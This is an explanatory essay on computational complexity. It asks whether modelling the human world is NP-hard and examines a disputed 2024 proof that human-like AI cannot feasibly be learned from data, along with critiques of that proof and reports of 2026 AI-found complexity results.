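# Is building a model of the human world NP-hard, and what can heuristics guarantee?

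## What it means to call world modelling NP-hard

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem, and how these requirements grow as the input gets longer. "NP-hard" is its formal term for problems that appear to have no fast general solution method. Thousands of ordinary planning problems are NP-hard, including routing a delivery van, packing a suitcase and drawing up an exam timetable.

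Some researchers argue that modelling the human world is also NP-hard, or something close to it. A world model is a representation of how people and their surroundings behave that a system can use to predict, answer questions and plan. They claim that finding a near-best model of this kind would take so long, on any computer, that learned AI systems must fall far short of one. The limit would be mathematical, so larger data centres and better training would not remove it. A 2024 proof reaches such a conclusion about learning human behaviour from examples, and other writers have used NP-hardness to argue for limits on superintelligence.

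Only an exactly stated computational problem can be NP-hard, and "model the human world" isn't one yet. A computational problem consists of a set of possible inputs and a rule for which outputs are correct. World modelling involves at least three tasks, which differ in both their inputs and their rules for correct outputs.

### Compressing, learning and reasoning

One job is to compress observations. The input is a record of what happened, written as a string of symbols x. The output is the model M that makes the total description length

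L(M) + L(x | M)

as small as possible, where L(M) is the number of bits it takes to state the model and L(x | M) is the number it takes to state the data to somebody who already has the model. Any regularity in the record is a chance to save bits, which is why a short description counts as a good model. The problem still isn't complete, because somebody has to say in what format models may come. Arbitrary computer programs, grammars and tables of common words give three different problems.

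Another job is learning to predict from examples. Here the input is a sample of cases, each pairing a situation with what a person did in it, and all drawn from some distribution D. Whoever sets the problem also fixes a class H of candidate predictors. The learner has to output a predictor h whose error rate on new cases from D is within a small margin ε of the best in the class:

error(h) ≤ (lowest error of any predictor in H) + ε

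Again, several choices matter a great deal: how rich H is, whether the learner may answer with a predictor from outside H, and whether the guarantee must hold for every D or only for one kind.

The remaining job is reasoning with a finished model. The input is the model and a question, such as how likely a shop is to be open given that its lights are on, or which sequence of actions gets a traveller to the airport by noon. The correct output is the answer the model implies.

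"World modelling is NP-hard" is neither true nor false until someone chooses a task and writes down the problem, because learning a model and using it can differ in difficulty. Someone who has the key to a good cipher can decode a message quickly, so that model is easy to use, but working out the key from encrypted messages is supposed to be infeasible. If a railway handed over its complete rulebook, there would be nothing left to learn, but it might still be extremely hard to tell whether the rules permit any timetable at all.

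### Polynomial time, P, NP and 3-SAT

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on every input of size n is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", though many people misread it as "not polynomial". Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

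The standard example of a problem in NP is 3-SAT: given a list of conditions, each offering three alternatives, decide whether some setting of the true/false values satisfies all of them. Here is a small instance about a dinner party:

- Ana comes, or Ben comes, or Carla stays home.
- Ana stays home, or Carla comes, or Dev comes.
- Ben stays home, or Carla stays home, or Dev stays home.

Inviting only Ana and Dev satisfies all three lines, which anyone can confirm by reading them once. This guest list is the certificate. It was also easy to find, because four people allow only 16 possible guest lists. With 100 people there are 2¹⁰⁰, but checking a proposed guest list still takes one pass through the lines.

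Theorists compare problems using reductions, which are fast translations of one problem into another that preserve the answer. Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh explain in *Lower bounds based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis* that a reduction shows that a "too fast" solution to the target problem would give a too fast solution to the original one. To show that a new problem is hard, one therefore translates 3-SAT into it. Translating the new problem into 3-SAT would only show that it is no harder than 3-SAT.

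A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The Cook–Levin theorem of 1971 showed that satisfiability problems like the dinner-party one are NP-complete. In 1972 Richard Karp used reductions to show that other problems are NP-complete too, and researchers have since done the same for thousands more.

One version of the reasoning task is easily shown to be NP-hard. In this version, the finished model is a list of rules about who comes to dinner, and the task is to decide whether any evening could obey them all. A 3-SAT instance can be copied into such a model in a single pass, so a fast method that worked for arbitrary rules would also solve 3-SAT quickly. This implies nothing about compressing or learning, and it does not hold for every kind of rule. If each rule offers two alternatives instead of three, the problem is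 in P. Similarly, deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured so that no linked pair matches is in P with two colours and NP-complete with three.

### What the growth rates amount to

An exascale supercomputer performs about 10¹⁸ steps a second. It would need about 40,000 years to perform 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or roughly 1.27 × 10³⁰. An algorithm that needs n³ steps takes a million on an input of size 100, and the same machine would finish in a trillionth of a second.

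Adding one guest to the list doubles the 40,000 years but adds only about 3% to the cubic algorithm's work. Even a machine a million times faster could handle only 20 more guests in the same 40,000 years, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

These comparisons explain why theorists treat polynomial time as the dividing line, but this is a convention. An essay in Communications of the ACM calls it questionable to equate P with "efficiently solvable". An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial, but at n = 100 it needs 10²⁰⁰ steps, far more than the 2¹⁰⁰ needed by an exponential algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps.

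### Worst cases, typical cases and near-best answers

Running times in complexity theory are normally worst-case, meaning the time taken on the hardest input of each size. An average-case running time is the average over inputs drawn from some distribution, so any claim about it must specify the distribution. The dinner party problem is easy when there are many guests and few conditions, because almost any guest list will do. Other ways of generating the conditions may produce much harder cases.

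NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P differs from NP, any polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem must fail on a number of inputs that grows faster than any polynomial. But there are exponentially many inputs of each size, so the share on which it fails could still shrink toward zero.

The claim about world models also covers near-best models, so showing that the best one is hard to find isn't enough to establish it. An approximation ratio is a proved limit, for all inputs, on how far an algorithm's answer can be from the best one. In the dinner party example, the host might have a longer list and settle for meeting as many conditions as possible. If every guest decides by coin flip, a condition that mentions three different people fails in one of the eight equally likely outcomes, so on average seven eighths of the conditions hold. The host can turn that average into a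 guarantee by deciding for the guests one at a time, each time choosing the option that leaves the higher average over the remaining coin flips. The average never falls, so after the last decision at least seven eighths of the conditions hold, whatever the list. The procedure runs in polynomial time.

How closely polynomial-time algorithms can approximate the best answer varies from problem to problem. Finding the most valuable load under a weight limit is NP-hard, but polynomial-time algorithms can come within any fixed percentage of the best answer. For other problems, even finding a good approximation is NP-hard. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture would add a whole range of optimisation problems to this group, by making it NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming. Semidefinite programming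 here means replacing yes/no choices with continuous quantities, solving that easier problem and converting the result back. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a claimed proof of the conjecture with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Aaronson was "pretty sure" of it the next day, but added that apparently no human had yet understood it.

A heuristic is a method that people use because it tends to work, with or without a proved guarantee. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI*, an essay on everyday planning, gives a typical one for arranging a meeting. The organiser finds a time that suits the person with the fullest diary, then fits in the person with the next fullest, and goes back a step if someone can't make it. This usually works, but with enough people and full enough diaries, the organiser may have to go back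 an enormous number of times. The seven-eighths procedure above is also a heuristic, and it comes with a guarantee.

### Intractable is weaker than uncomputable

Theorists call a problem intractable if no polynomial-time algorithm solves it. Showing that a problem is intractable usually requires an assumption such as P not equal to NP. A problem is uncomputable if no algorithm solves it, however long it runs. The halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop, is uncomputable. 3-SAT is computable, since trying every combination of truth values always ends with the right answer. Deciding whether statements about adding whole numbers are true is also computable, but it provably takes more than exponential time.

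NP-hardness is only a lower bound on a problem's difficulty. The halting problem is NP-hard, and no algorithm can solve it, so knowing that a problem is NP-hard isn't enough to tell whether it is slow to solve or impossible to solve.

People easily confuse these notions. In the discussion beneath *10 quick takes about AGI*, a list of short arguments about future AI, a commenter calls the whole world model "a chaotic incomputable system", arguing that nobody knows for certain who will learn of a plan or how they will react. That uncertainty is a real obstacle, but it comes from a lack of information. Chaos is a different obstacle, because small errors in the starting data grow until the forecast is useless, even when each step of the simulation takes little computation. Neither obstacle makes the problem uncomputable or NP-hard.

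### The condition that P differs from NP

NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, which discusses the autumn 2026 results, notes that the Clay Mathematics Institute still lists the question as unsolved. If P equalled NP, every NP-complete problem would have a polynomial-time algorithm, though possibly one with a very large exponent.

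Few specialists expect P to equal NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, is 96% confident that they differ. His confidence fell from 97% to 95% in the autumn, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced unexpectedly fast algorithms for 3-SAT. It rose a point in November, after both companies released proofs that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP question about circuits built from additions and multiplications. A day later Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he now feels a proof that P differs from NP "is not far". These numbers are one expert's hunches, and the changes between them are tiny. For practical purposes, assuming that P differs from NP is a mild condition, but a theorem that depends on it should state it.

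The class P also covers only deterministic algorithms, but training an AI system usually involves random choices. To rule out fast randomised algorithms for NP-complete problems, theorists need a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which is that no such algorithms exist. Most theorists believe this, and most also doubt that quantum computers could solve these problems quickly.

### NP-hard does not mean exponential

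Even if P differs from NP, an NP-hard problem doesn't necessarily take exponential time, because a running time can grow faster than any polynomial and still be slower than exponential. Lokshtanov and colleagues point out that P ≠ NP doesn't rule out an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time is n raised to a multiple of log n, though such an algorithm would have surprised everybody. Popular accounts often go further than the theory, as when *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard* states that solving NP-hard problems "requires computation time that grows exponentially with size".

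Some NP-hard problems have long had faster-than-exponential algorithms. For example, choosing k points on a network so that no two share a link is NP-hard even when the network is planar, meaning it can be drawn on a flat page with no lines crossing. But an algorithm for the planar case runs in time 2 raised to a multiple of √k, apart from polynomial factors.

Even truly exponential running times can grow at very different rates. When Lokshtanov and colleagues wrote their survey, the fastest known algorithm for 3-SAT took about 1.30704ⁿ steps, compared with 2ⁿ for trying every combination. The table compares four growth rates on the machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, ignoring constants and polynomial factors.

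| Steps | Kind of growth | Time at n = 100 | Time at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n³ | polynomial | a millionth of a microsecond | a thousandth of a microsecond |
| n^(log₂ n) | between the two | 20 microseconds | 25,000 years |
| 1.30704ⁿ | exponential | 0.4 microseconds | about 10⁹¹ years |
| 2ⁿ | exponential | 40,000 years | over 10²⁷⁵ years |

At 100 variables, the better exponential algorithm finishes sooner than the one whose running time grows more slowly. At 1,000 variables, the slower-growing one finishes first, but both take too long to be practical. So we can't determine whether a problem is practical to solve at a given size just from knowing that it is NP-hard, or even that it takes exponential time.

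Theorists needed another assumption to get from "not polynomial" to "exponential". The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the statement that, for some positive constant s, no algorithm solves 3-SAT on n variables and m conditions in 2^(sn) steps times a polynomial in n + m. Impagliazzo and Paturi (2013), in *Exact Complexity and Satisfiability*, explained that they called it a "hypothesis" rather than a "conjecture" because they were "agnostic about whether it is actually true". ETH is also weaker than newspapers tend to suggest. It is compatible with the 1.30704ⁿ algorithm, which comes nowhere near trying every combination, so The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* is wrong to present ETH as the idea that one has to try every combination "or close to it".

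The hypothesis was probably refuted in October 2026. On the 26th, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had found a deterministic algorithm that counts the solutions of such formulas in subexponential time, meaning that for every positive s, its running time is below 2^(sn) once n is large enough. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that Anthropic announced a nearly identical proof a few hours later, and that the practical effect on everyday computing is very limited for now. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof establishes a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but still refutes ETH.

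Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi agreed to lead an outside review together with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had doubted ETH for years. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* quotes their warning that nobody should take their involvement as certification. The title of *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) indicates that the review was still unfinished on 7 November. By late November, Aaronson was treating the refutation as a fact, and his working assumption is that proofs directly from the two companies are correct unless somebody shows otherwise. Two announcements and a machine check are strong evidence. Human readers still have to judge what a machine check leaves open, which is mainly whether the formal statement matches the one people care about.

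If the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) stands, 3-SAT would be NP-complete and still solvable in less than exponential time, so the common inference from NP-hardness to exponential time would be false as well as unproved. Proofs of NP-hardness would still hold because they don't rely on ETH, but arguments that use ETH to show that some part of world modelling must take exponential time would rest on a false premise.

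### One world and one dataset

"Polynomial" and "exponential" describe how running time grows as inputs get longer without limit, so they apply only to infinite families of inputs. It is therefore a category mistake to say that our world, with the data we have, is NP-hard to model. Suppose the world is finite and we have one dataset from it. Some string of bits is the best model of that dataset, by whatever measure one prefers, and a program that just prints that string runs very fast. Nobody knows which program this is, and finding it is the entire difficulty in practice, but the definition counts only the program's running time. The same argument applies to any finite collection of datasets, because a program can store the best model for each one in a lookup table.

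*10 quick takes about AGI* draws a sweeping conclusion from this point, that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or people. A particular instance may have some regularity to exploit, an approximation may be good enough, or there may be a way to avoid the problem altogether. Researchers can sometimes solve very large instances. By 2004 they had found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden and proved that no shorter one exists, though the general routing problem remains NP-hard.

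The conclusion is still too strong. A reply in the discussion under the same piece concedes that some cryptographic algorithms would probably defeat even a superintelligence, which is a practical limit. That limit rests on the hardness of typical instances, a much stronger property than NP-hardness. The more relevant objection is that developers want a learning method that handles whatever data comes next, not just one dataset, so the method does face a family of inputs. If the problem is NP-hard on that family, and P differs from NP, then no polynomial-time method gets every member right.

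A problem's difficulty depends on which family of inputs it covers. Consider placing cameras at k junctions so that every street has a camera on at least one end. This is NP-hard when k is free to grow, but Lokshtanov and colleagues cite an algorithm whose exponential part is only 1.2738ᵏ. For 50 cameras, that is about 180,000, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the city, so the problem stays manageable on a huge street map as long as the number of cameras is small. The human world may or may not have similar restrictions that keep the actual inputs away from the hard cases. A proof that a world-modelling problem is NP-hard typically encodes 3-SAT formulas, or instances of some other hard problem, as datasets or models. Its bearing on a real system depends on whether the data people actually produce ever resemble those encodings, which the definition of NP-hardness cannot settle.

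## Learning human behaviour from examples: a disputed proof

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that no feasible method can learn to behave as people do from samples of human behaviour. They wrote the paper for cognitive scientists, whom they wanted to dissuade from treating AI systems as models of the mind. They also wanted to rebut the prediction that human-level AI is inevitable and close.

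They grant that thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves as people do exists in principle. But they deny that anybody could find it by training on data in a realistic amount of time. Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied the same year that the theorem is about learning in general and has no established connection to people.

### The problem they formalise

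Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw any number of examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with a behaviour b that a person showed in it, written as a string of m bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the subset that people might show in situation s. If behaviours are three bits long, there are eight possible behaviours. If people might show two of them in a given situation, a random guess is human-like 25% of the time.

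They call the engineer's task AI-by-Learning. Given a size limit K and a way of sampling from D, the engineer has to find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A which, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

for situations s drawn from D. The first term on the right is the success rate of random guessing. Both δ(n) and ε(n) only have to be non-negligible, meaning that for some fixed power d they are at least 1/nᵈ once n is large enough. This is a very low bar. With n = 100 and both quantities equal to 1/n, the engineer in the example above would succeed by producing, in one training attempt out of 100, a program that is human-like 26% of the time.

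The engineer also gets data with no measurement errors or sampling bias, and may use any training method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. By assumption, a good enough program exists. The engineer may also assume that every candidate program runs in polynomial time, so any hardness comes from finding the program and not from running it. The language for writing candidates need only be able to express feedforward neural networks, logical circuits or finite state machines. Since real engineers have worse data and must meet a higher standard, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of AI-by-Learning is a lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI from human data.

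### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

Their main result, the Ingenia Theorem, is that AI-by-Learning is intractable. They prove it by reduction from a problem they call Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is an integer k and a way of sampling pairs (x, y), where x has n bits and y has one. Whoever poses the problem also promises that one of two cases holds:

- The perfect case: some efficient program of length at most k predicts y from x with probability 1.
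- The chance case: every program of length at most k, however slow, predicts y with probability at most 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a fixed constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to determine which case holds. At n = 100 and c = 0.1, the best short program in the chance case beats a coin flip by only about 10⁻¹⁹, so the gap between the two cases is nearly as large as possible.

Even so, nobody knows a fast way to tell the two cases apart, and the obstacle is computing time, not data. Suppose k is 1,000 bits and we draw 2,000 examples. In the perfect case, at least one program of permitted length matches all of them. In the chance case, any given program matches all of them with a probability of about 1 in 2²⁰⁰⁰, and there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs, so almost certainly none does. The 2,000 examples are therefore almost certainly enough to distinguish the cases, but the obvious way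 to do it is to try every program. Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up would take an astronomical amount of resources, "such as time and number of samples", but the theorem supports only the claim about time.

Now suppose that somebody had a fast learner for AI-by-Learning. They could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give the learner samples of (x, y), with x in the role of the situation and y in the role of the behaviour, and set K = k.
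2. Run it many times, because each run only has to succeed with probability δ(n).
3. Test every program it produces on fresh samples.
4. Take the program with the best score. If it does clearly better than a coin flip, answer "perfect", and otherwise answer "chance".

Suppose again that n = 100, with δ(n) and ε(n) both equal to 1/n. In the perfect case, 500 runs have a better than 99% chance of producing at least one program that is right at least 51% of the time. Testing each program on 200,000 fresh samples measures its success rate to within a fraction of a percentage point, so such a program will almost certainly pass a threshold of 50.5%. In the chance case, no program of permitted length is really better than a coin flip, and the probability that any of the 500 passes by luck is about 0.2%. The number of runs and tests grows only polynomially with n, so a fast learner would yield a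 fast randomised algorithm for Perfect-vs-Chance, with a small probability of error.

### Why Perfect-vs-Chance is hard

The hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance comes from Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022), which settled a question that the theorist Ker-I Ko had raised three decades earlier. The question was difficult because most proofs in complexity theory still work if every computer gets instant answers from the same imaginary helper, and Ko had proved that no argument of that kind could establish the result.

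Hirahara's reduction is randomised, so a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP. The Ingenia Theorem therefore depends on the assumption that some problem in NP has no such algorithm, not just on P ≠ NP.

The proof starts from a problem about access rules. A safe has n keyholders, and a rule determines which groups of them can open it. Adding a person to a group never takes its access away. The task is to find the size of the smallest group that can open the safe. This is NP-hard, and so is approximating that size to within a certain factor that grows slowly with n.

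Hirahara turns the rule into a dataset. He gives each keyholder a long random string of λ bits that stays the same in every example. For each example, he flips a coin and splits the result into shares, one for each keyholder. The split follows the access rule, so the shares of any group that could open the safe determine the coin flip, and the shares of any other group carry no information about it. He then encrypts each share with a one-time key computed from that keyholder's string and some fresh random numbers. The encrypted shares and the random numbers form x, and the coin flip is y.

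If a small group can open the safe, a program that contains its members' strings can decrypt their shares, reconstruct the coin flip and predict y every time. The program's length is about λ times the size of the group. If only large groups can open the safe, a short program can't hold enough strings, because random strings can't be compressed. A program with 10λ bits can hold the information in only about ten of them. It can't distinguish the remaining shares from noise, so it predicts y no better than by guessing. Anyone who could tell whether a short program predicts the data could therefore tell whether a small group can open the safe.

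The hard part is proving that a short program can't get around this, for instance by storing a little information about every string. Hirahara measures how much information a program contains about a string by how many extra bits are needed to write the string down, given the program. He proves that only a few strings can be written down with a small number of extra bits, and that the program can't distinguish the shares of all the others from random bits.

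### Human behaviour and arbitrary distributions

The hard datasets in this proof consist of encrypted pieces of coin flips. Van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge that Perfect-vs-Chance is "somewhat unnatural" and has no special connection to human cognition. That alone is not an objection, because NP-hardness proofs often start from an artificial problem, but the instances of that problem must translate into genuine instances of the target problem.

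Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof by van Rooij and colleagues uses D for two different distributions. When they introduce AI-by-Learning, D is the distribution of situations and human behaviours. In the reduction, they give the learner samples from whatever distribution appears in Perfect-vs-Chance, and their appendix assumes a learner that succeeds "regardless of the distribution". But a learner could be excellent at picking up human behaviour and still be hopeless at encrypted coin flips. Its answers on the coin flips would then be useless, and no contradiction would follow.

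There are two ways to read the theorem. If D can be any distribution that a polynomial-time algorithm can sample from, Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can go through. But then AI-by-Learning is the problem of learning arbitrary functions from examples, and theorists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some easily computed functions can't be learned in feasible time. If D is the distribution of human behaviour, the theorem would be new and important, but nobody has given a reduction to that problem.

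He illustrates this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof never uses any property of human behaviour, so replacing "human-like AI" with "classifying the images in ImageNet" gives an equally good proof that this task is intractable. Yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. Guerzhoy also gives a simpler example, learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. The same substitution would "prove" this intractable, though it is easy for images of any size. This example therefore avoids the possible objection that ImageNet is a single finite collection, while the theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complex.

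Van Rooij and colleagues restrict D to distributions that can be sampled in polynomial time. Guerzhoy answers that this excludes very little. Many easily sampled distributions produce strings that no person would write, or illegal chess moves. Human behaviour has a lot of structure, both in the situations people meet and in how they respond, and a learner may be able to exploit it.

The same objection undermines the claim to have found a lower bound. Clean data and a low bar for success make the engineer's task easier than the real one, but the engineer's method must also work on every distribution, including ones designed to defeat it, and real developers don't face that requirement. Since the engineer's task is easier in some ways and harder in others, its difficulty gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on the difficulty of the real one.

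Restricting the problem to the one distribution that people produce does not help either. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some algorithm generates human behaviour, and they allow that it may run in polynomial time. If it does, then for any K large enough to hold it, a "learning method" that ignores the data and prints that algorithm counts as a fast solution, just as it would for a single dataset. Intractability therefore requires a family of distributions. The theorem is true for the family of all samplable distributions, but that family is not specific to people. To get a theorem about people, someone would have to define a narrower family, such as all the populations that humans could have been, and prove hardness for that.

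*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) lists Guerzhoy's critique as a 2026 article in Computational Brain & Behavior, which also published the original proof. Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

### What a repaired proof would need

A mathematical reduction to human behaviour needs a mathematical description of that behaviour, or at least of some features that any human-like distribution must have, and no such description exists. One could try to argue that people do so many different things that the distribution is "almost" arbitrary and so must contain hard instances. Guerzhoy thinks a proof of this would be very interesting, but says van Rooij and colleagues don't provide one.

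A related approach is to look for subsets of human behaviour that are hard to learn. People can follow instructions, so the record of human behaviour may include people carrying out algorithms whose outputs are infeasible to learn, such as cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input and are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Guerzhoy sees several difficulties. People have little working memory and would need pen and paper for such a calculation, and learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps they wrote down. People may also only ever carry out algorithms that are close to published ones, and a learner whose data include a Python version of the algorithm would hardly need to work it out from inputs and outputs.

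Leaving out the intermediate steps makes the problem harder, but it can also make it pointless. If somebody encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a secret list of random digits used only once, no learner can predict the encrypted text without seeing the pad. Guerzhoy calls this example neither natural nor interesting, and asks that any hard subset be worth learning in itself. Under the definition of AI-by-Learning, unpredictability alone can't make the problem hard, because the learner only has to do something a person might have done. With a secret pad, the person might have written any string of the right length, so a learner would pass by printing random digits.

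A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. The "no free lunch" theorems imply that without any assumption about the problem, no learning method is better than any other. But on a particular kind of problem, some methods are much better than others. Convolutional neural networks apply the same small pattern detectors all over an image, which suits photographs because an edge or an eye looks much the same wherever it appears. There may be a bias that suits human behaviour as well. Guerzhoy raises this as a challenge for future proofs, not as the error in the existing one. He accepts that people may never find the right bias, but says nobody has proved that they can't.

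Children are some evidence that a suitable bias exists. They learn to talk, argue and follow table manners within a couple of decades, from a limited number of examples. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, then at least one learning procedure works on the human distribution. But children start with brains shaped by evolution, and they learn by acting in the world as well as by observing it. So their success doesn't show that an engineer could find an equally good procedure, or that recorded examples would be enough.

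Guerzhoy makes a similar argument about evolution in his 2026 paper. If the physical world produced creatures with human-level language, and producing them is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place on Earth. He thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP, so assuming it may beg the question against AI. This argument is weaker than his critique of the proof. An NP-hard family of problems can have any number of easy members, so evolution could have produced human-level language without good luck even if P ≠ NP. Evolution also only had to produce something that survived, while AI-by-Learning requires matching behaviour that is given in advance.

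Guerzhoy doesn't claim that human behaviour is learnable or that anyone will build human-level AI. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved such AI is inevitable. He leaves open whether somebody could repair their theorem, though he doubts that this style of proof can get past the barriers he describes.

### Letting the learner write a longer program

The size limit creates another gap between the theorem and practice. Step 1 of the reduction sets K = k, so the learner can only return programs of length at most k. The reduction needs this limit because the chance case rules out good predictions only by short programs. If the learner could return longer programs, it might find one that predicts well even in the chance case. The test would then return "perfect" instead of "chance", and the reduction would fail.

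This does happen with Hirahara's datasets. In his perfect case, the short program computes a linear function, so y depends only on whether certain bits of x contain an odd or even number of ones. Hirahara notes that Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations, easily finds a rule that fits such data. Each example gives one equation, and a little more than n examples are usually enough. The resulting program lists which bits of x to count, so it is about n bits long, plus a fixed overhead. It predicts perfectly on data that are supposed to be too hard for every fast learner. The NP-hard problem is deciding whether a much shorter program would do as well.

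The reduction still works if the learner's program is slightly over the length limit. Hirahara's chance case covers all programs up to k·n^e bits, where the exponent e shrinks slowly toward zero as n grows, so a learner that exceeds the limit by a factor of less than n^e would still solve an NP-hard problem. But this factor grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, and increasing it is a serious research problem. Hirahara shows that a factor of 1.01n would be enough to prove that NP problems are hard on average if they are hard in the worst case, which theorists have tried and failed to prove for decades.

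Hirahara also measures length in bits of a general computer program, and points out that programs can describe a function more concisely than circuits can. Even if a perfect k-bit program exists, there may be no equivalent k-bit neural network. A version of the result for neural networks therefore has to prove hardness for limits on network size, and can't simply reuse the limit on program length.

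Van Rooij and colleagues describe K as the memory available to the engineer, and say the engineer can buy more and continue with a larger limit. This makes K much less important than it is in the proof. An engineer with enough memory for a program many times longer than the shortest good one is no longer solving the problem that Hirahara proved hard. Developers prefer small models because they are cheaper to run, but a model doesn't have to be close to the shortest possible to behave like a person.

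For arbitrary distributions, a different assumption closes this gap. As Hirahara notes, Valiant saw in 1984 that cryptography makes some functions infeasible to learn, however long a program the learner may write. This requires assuming that certain codes are secure, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* (Kabanets, Goldberg and Juvekar, 2026) gives conditional NP-hardness results for learning that rest on assumptions from cryptography and proof complexity. The general claim that no fast method can learn everything learnable in principle is therefore well supported, with or without a size limit. The more serious problem is that none of these results establishes a link to human behaviour.

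### Are existing systems "decoys"?

Developers made all real AI systems with feasible procedures, or by cutting short infeasible ones. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that, since no feasible procedure solves AI-by-Learning, these systems "necessarily fail to solve the intractable learning problem". They conclude that the systems must differ greatly from people, however impressive they look, and are at best "decoys".

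This argument relies on an inference from failing to solve a problem in general to failing on a particular instance. Someone who schedules meetings by starting with the busiest person's diary has no general solution to scheduling, but can still find a time for Tuesday's meeting. Similarly, every existing training method must fail on some distributions, but nothing in the theorem indicates that human behaviour is one of them.

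Results about typical instances would make a better starting point, because a method that fails on most inputs is more likely to fail on the one that matters. In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Hirahara and Nanashima prove that NP is hard on average exactly when it is hard on average to approximate the length of the shortest good program for a dataset, including datasets that no program fits perfectly. But someone would still have to show that the datasets in this average resemble the ones that human behaviour produces.

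Van Rooij and colleagues also state that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard of being non-negligibly better than chance. This is clearly false for at least one kind of human behaviour. Suppose the situation is the text that somebody has written so far, and the behaviour is the next word. If the vocabulary has 50,000 words, of which perhaps 100 would be appropriate at a given point, a random guess is appropriate one time in 500. A program that always answers "the" needs no training and is right about one time in 20, since this is roughly how often the word occurs in ordinary English. Language models do far better. The definition used by Van Rooij and colleagues allows any set of situations and behaviours, so it doesn't exclude the next word for being too small a part of behaviour. A standard this low also can't distinguish a good imitation of a person from a terrible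 one.

They also claim that however much AI improves, it will be "wrong in exponentially many situations". This may well be true, but it doesn't show that AI will often be wrong. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible situations of 100 bits. If they are all equally likely, a system that behaves in a human-like way in all but one in a million of them is wrong in about 10²⁴ situations. For any fixed error rate, the number of errors grows exponentially with n simply because the number of situations does. To compare a system with people, we need to know the share of situations in which it goes wrong, weighted by how often they occur, and the theorem gives no estimate of this for human data.

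The case for calling AI systems decoys therefore has to rest on tests of the systems themselves. Van Rooij and colleagues cite several in which apparent likeness to humans broke down under closer examination, in vision, speech recognition and judgements about language. They also cite evidence that some abilities that seemed to emerge suddenly in larger models resulted from the researchers' choice of metric. Regardless of the theorem, such tests are good evidence about the systems they cover, most of which date from 2023 or earlier. They don't show that later systems must fail in the same way. Van Rooij and colleagues, however, think the theorem guarantees that they will, and write that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. On that view, passing every test would only show that the tests were too easy, so no result could count against the claim.

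Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that if engineers could make approximate models of perception, language, reasoning and so on, they would still have no feasible way to put them together, because that would give them a feasible way to model the whole mind, which the theorem rules out. Even if the theorem did apply to human minds, this would only show that either some part or the assembly is intractable, not that any particular part is. To cover the parts as well, van Rooij and colleagues argue that capacities such as language and perception are general enough for the theorem to apply to each of them directly. That step needs the same missing reduction, this time to the distribution of human language or perception.

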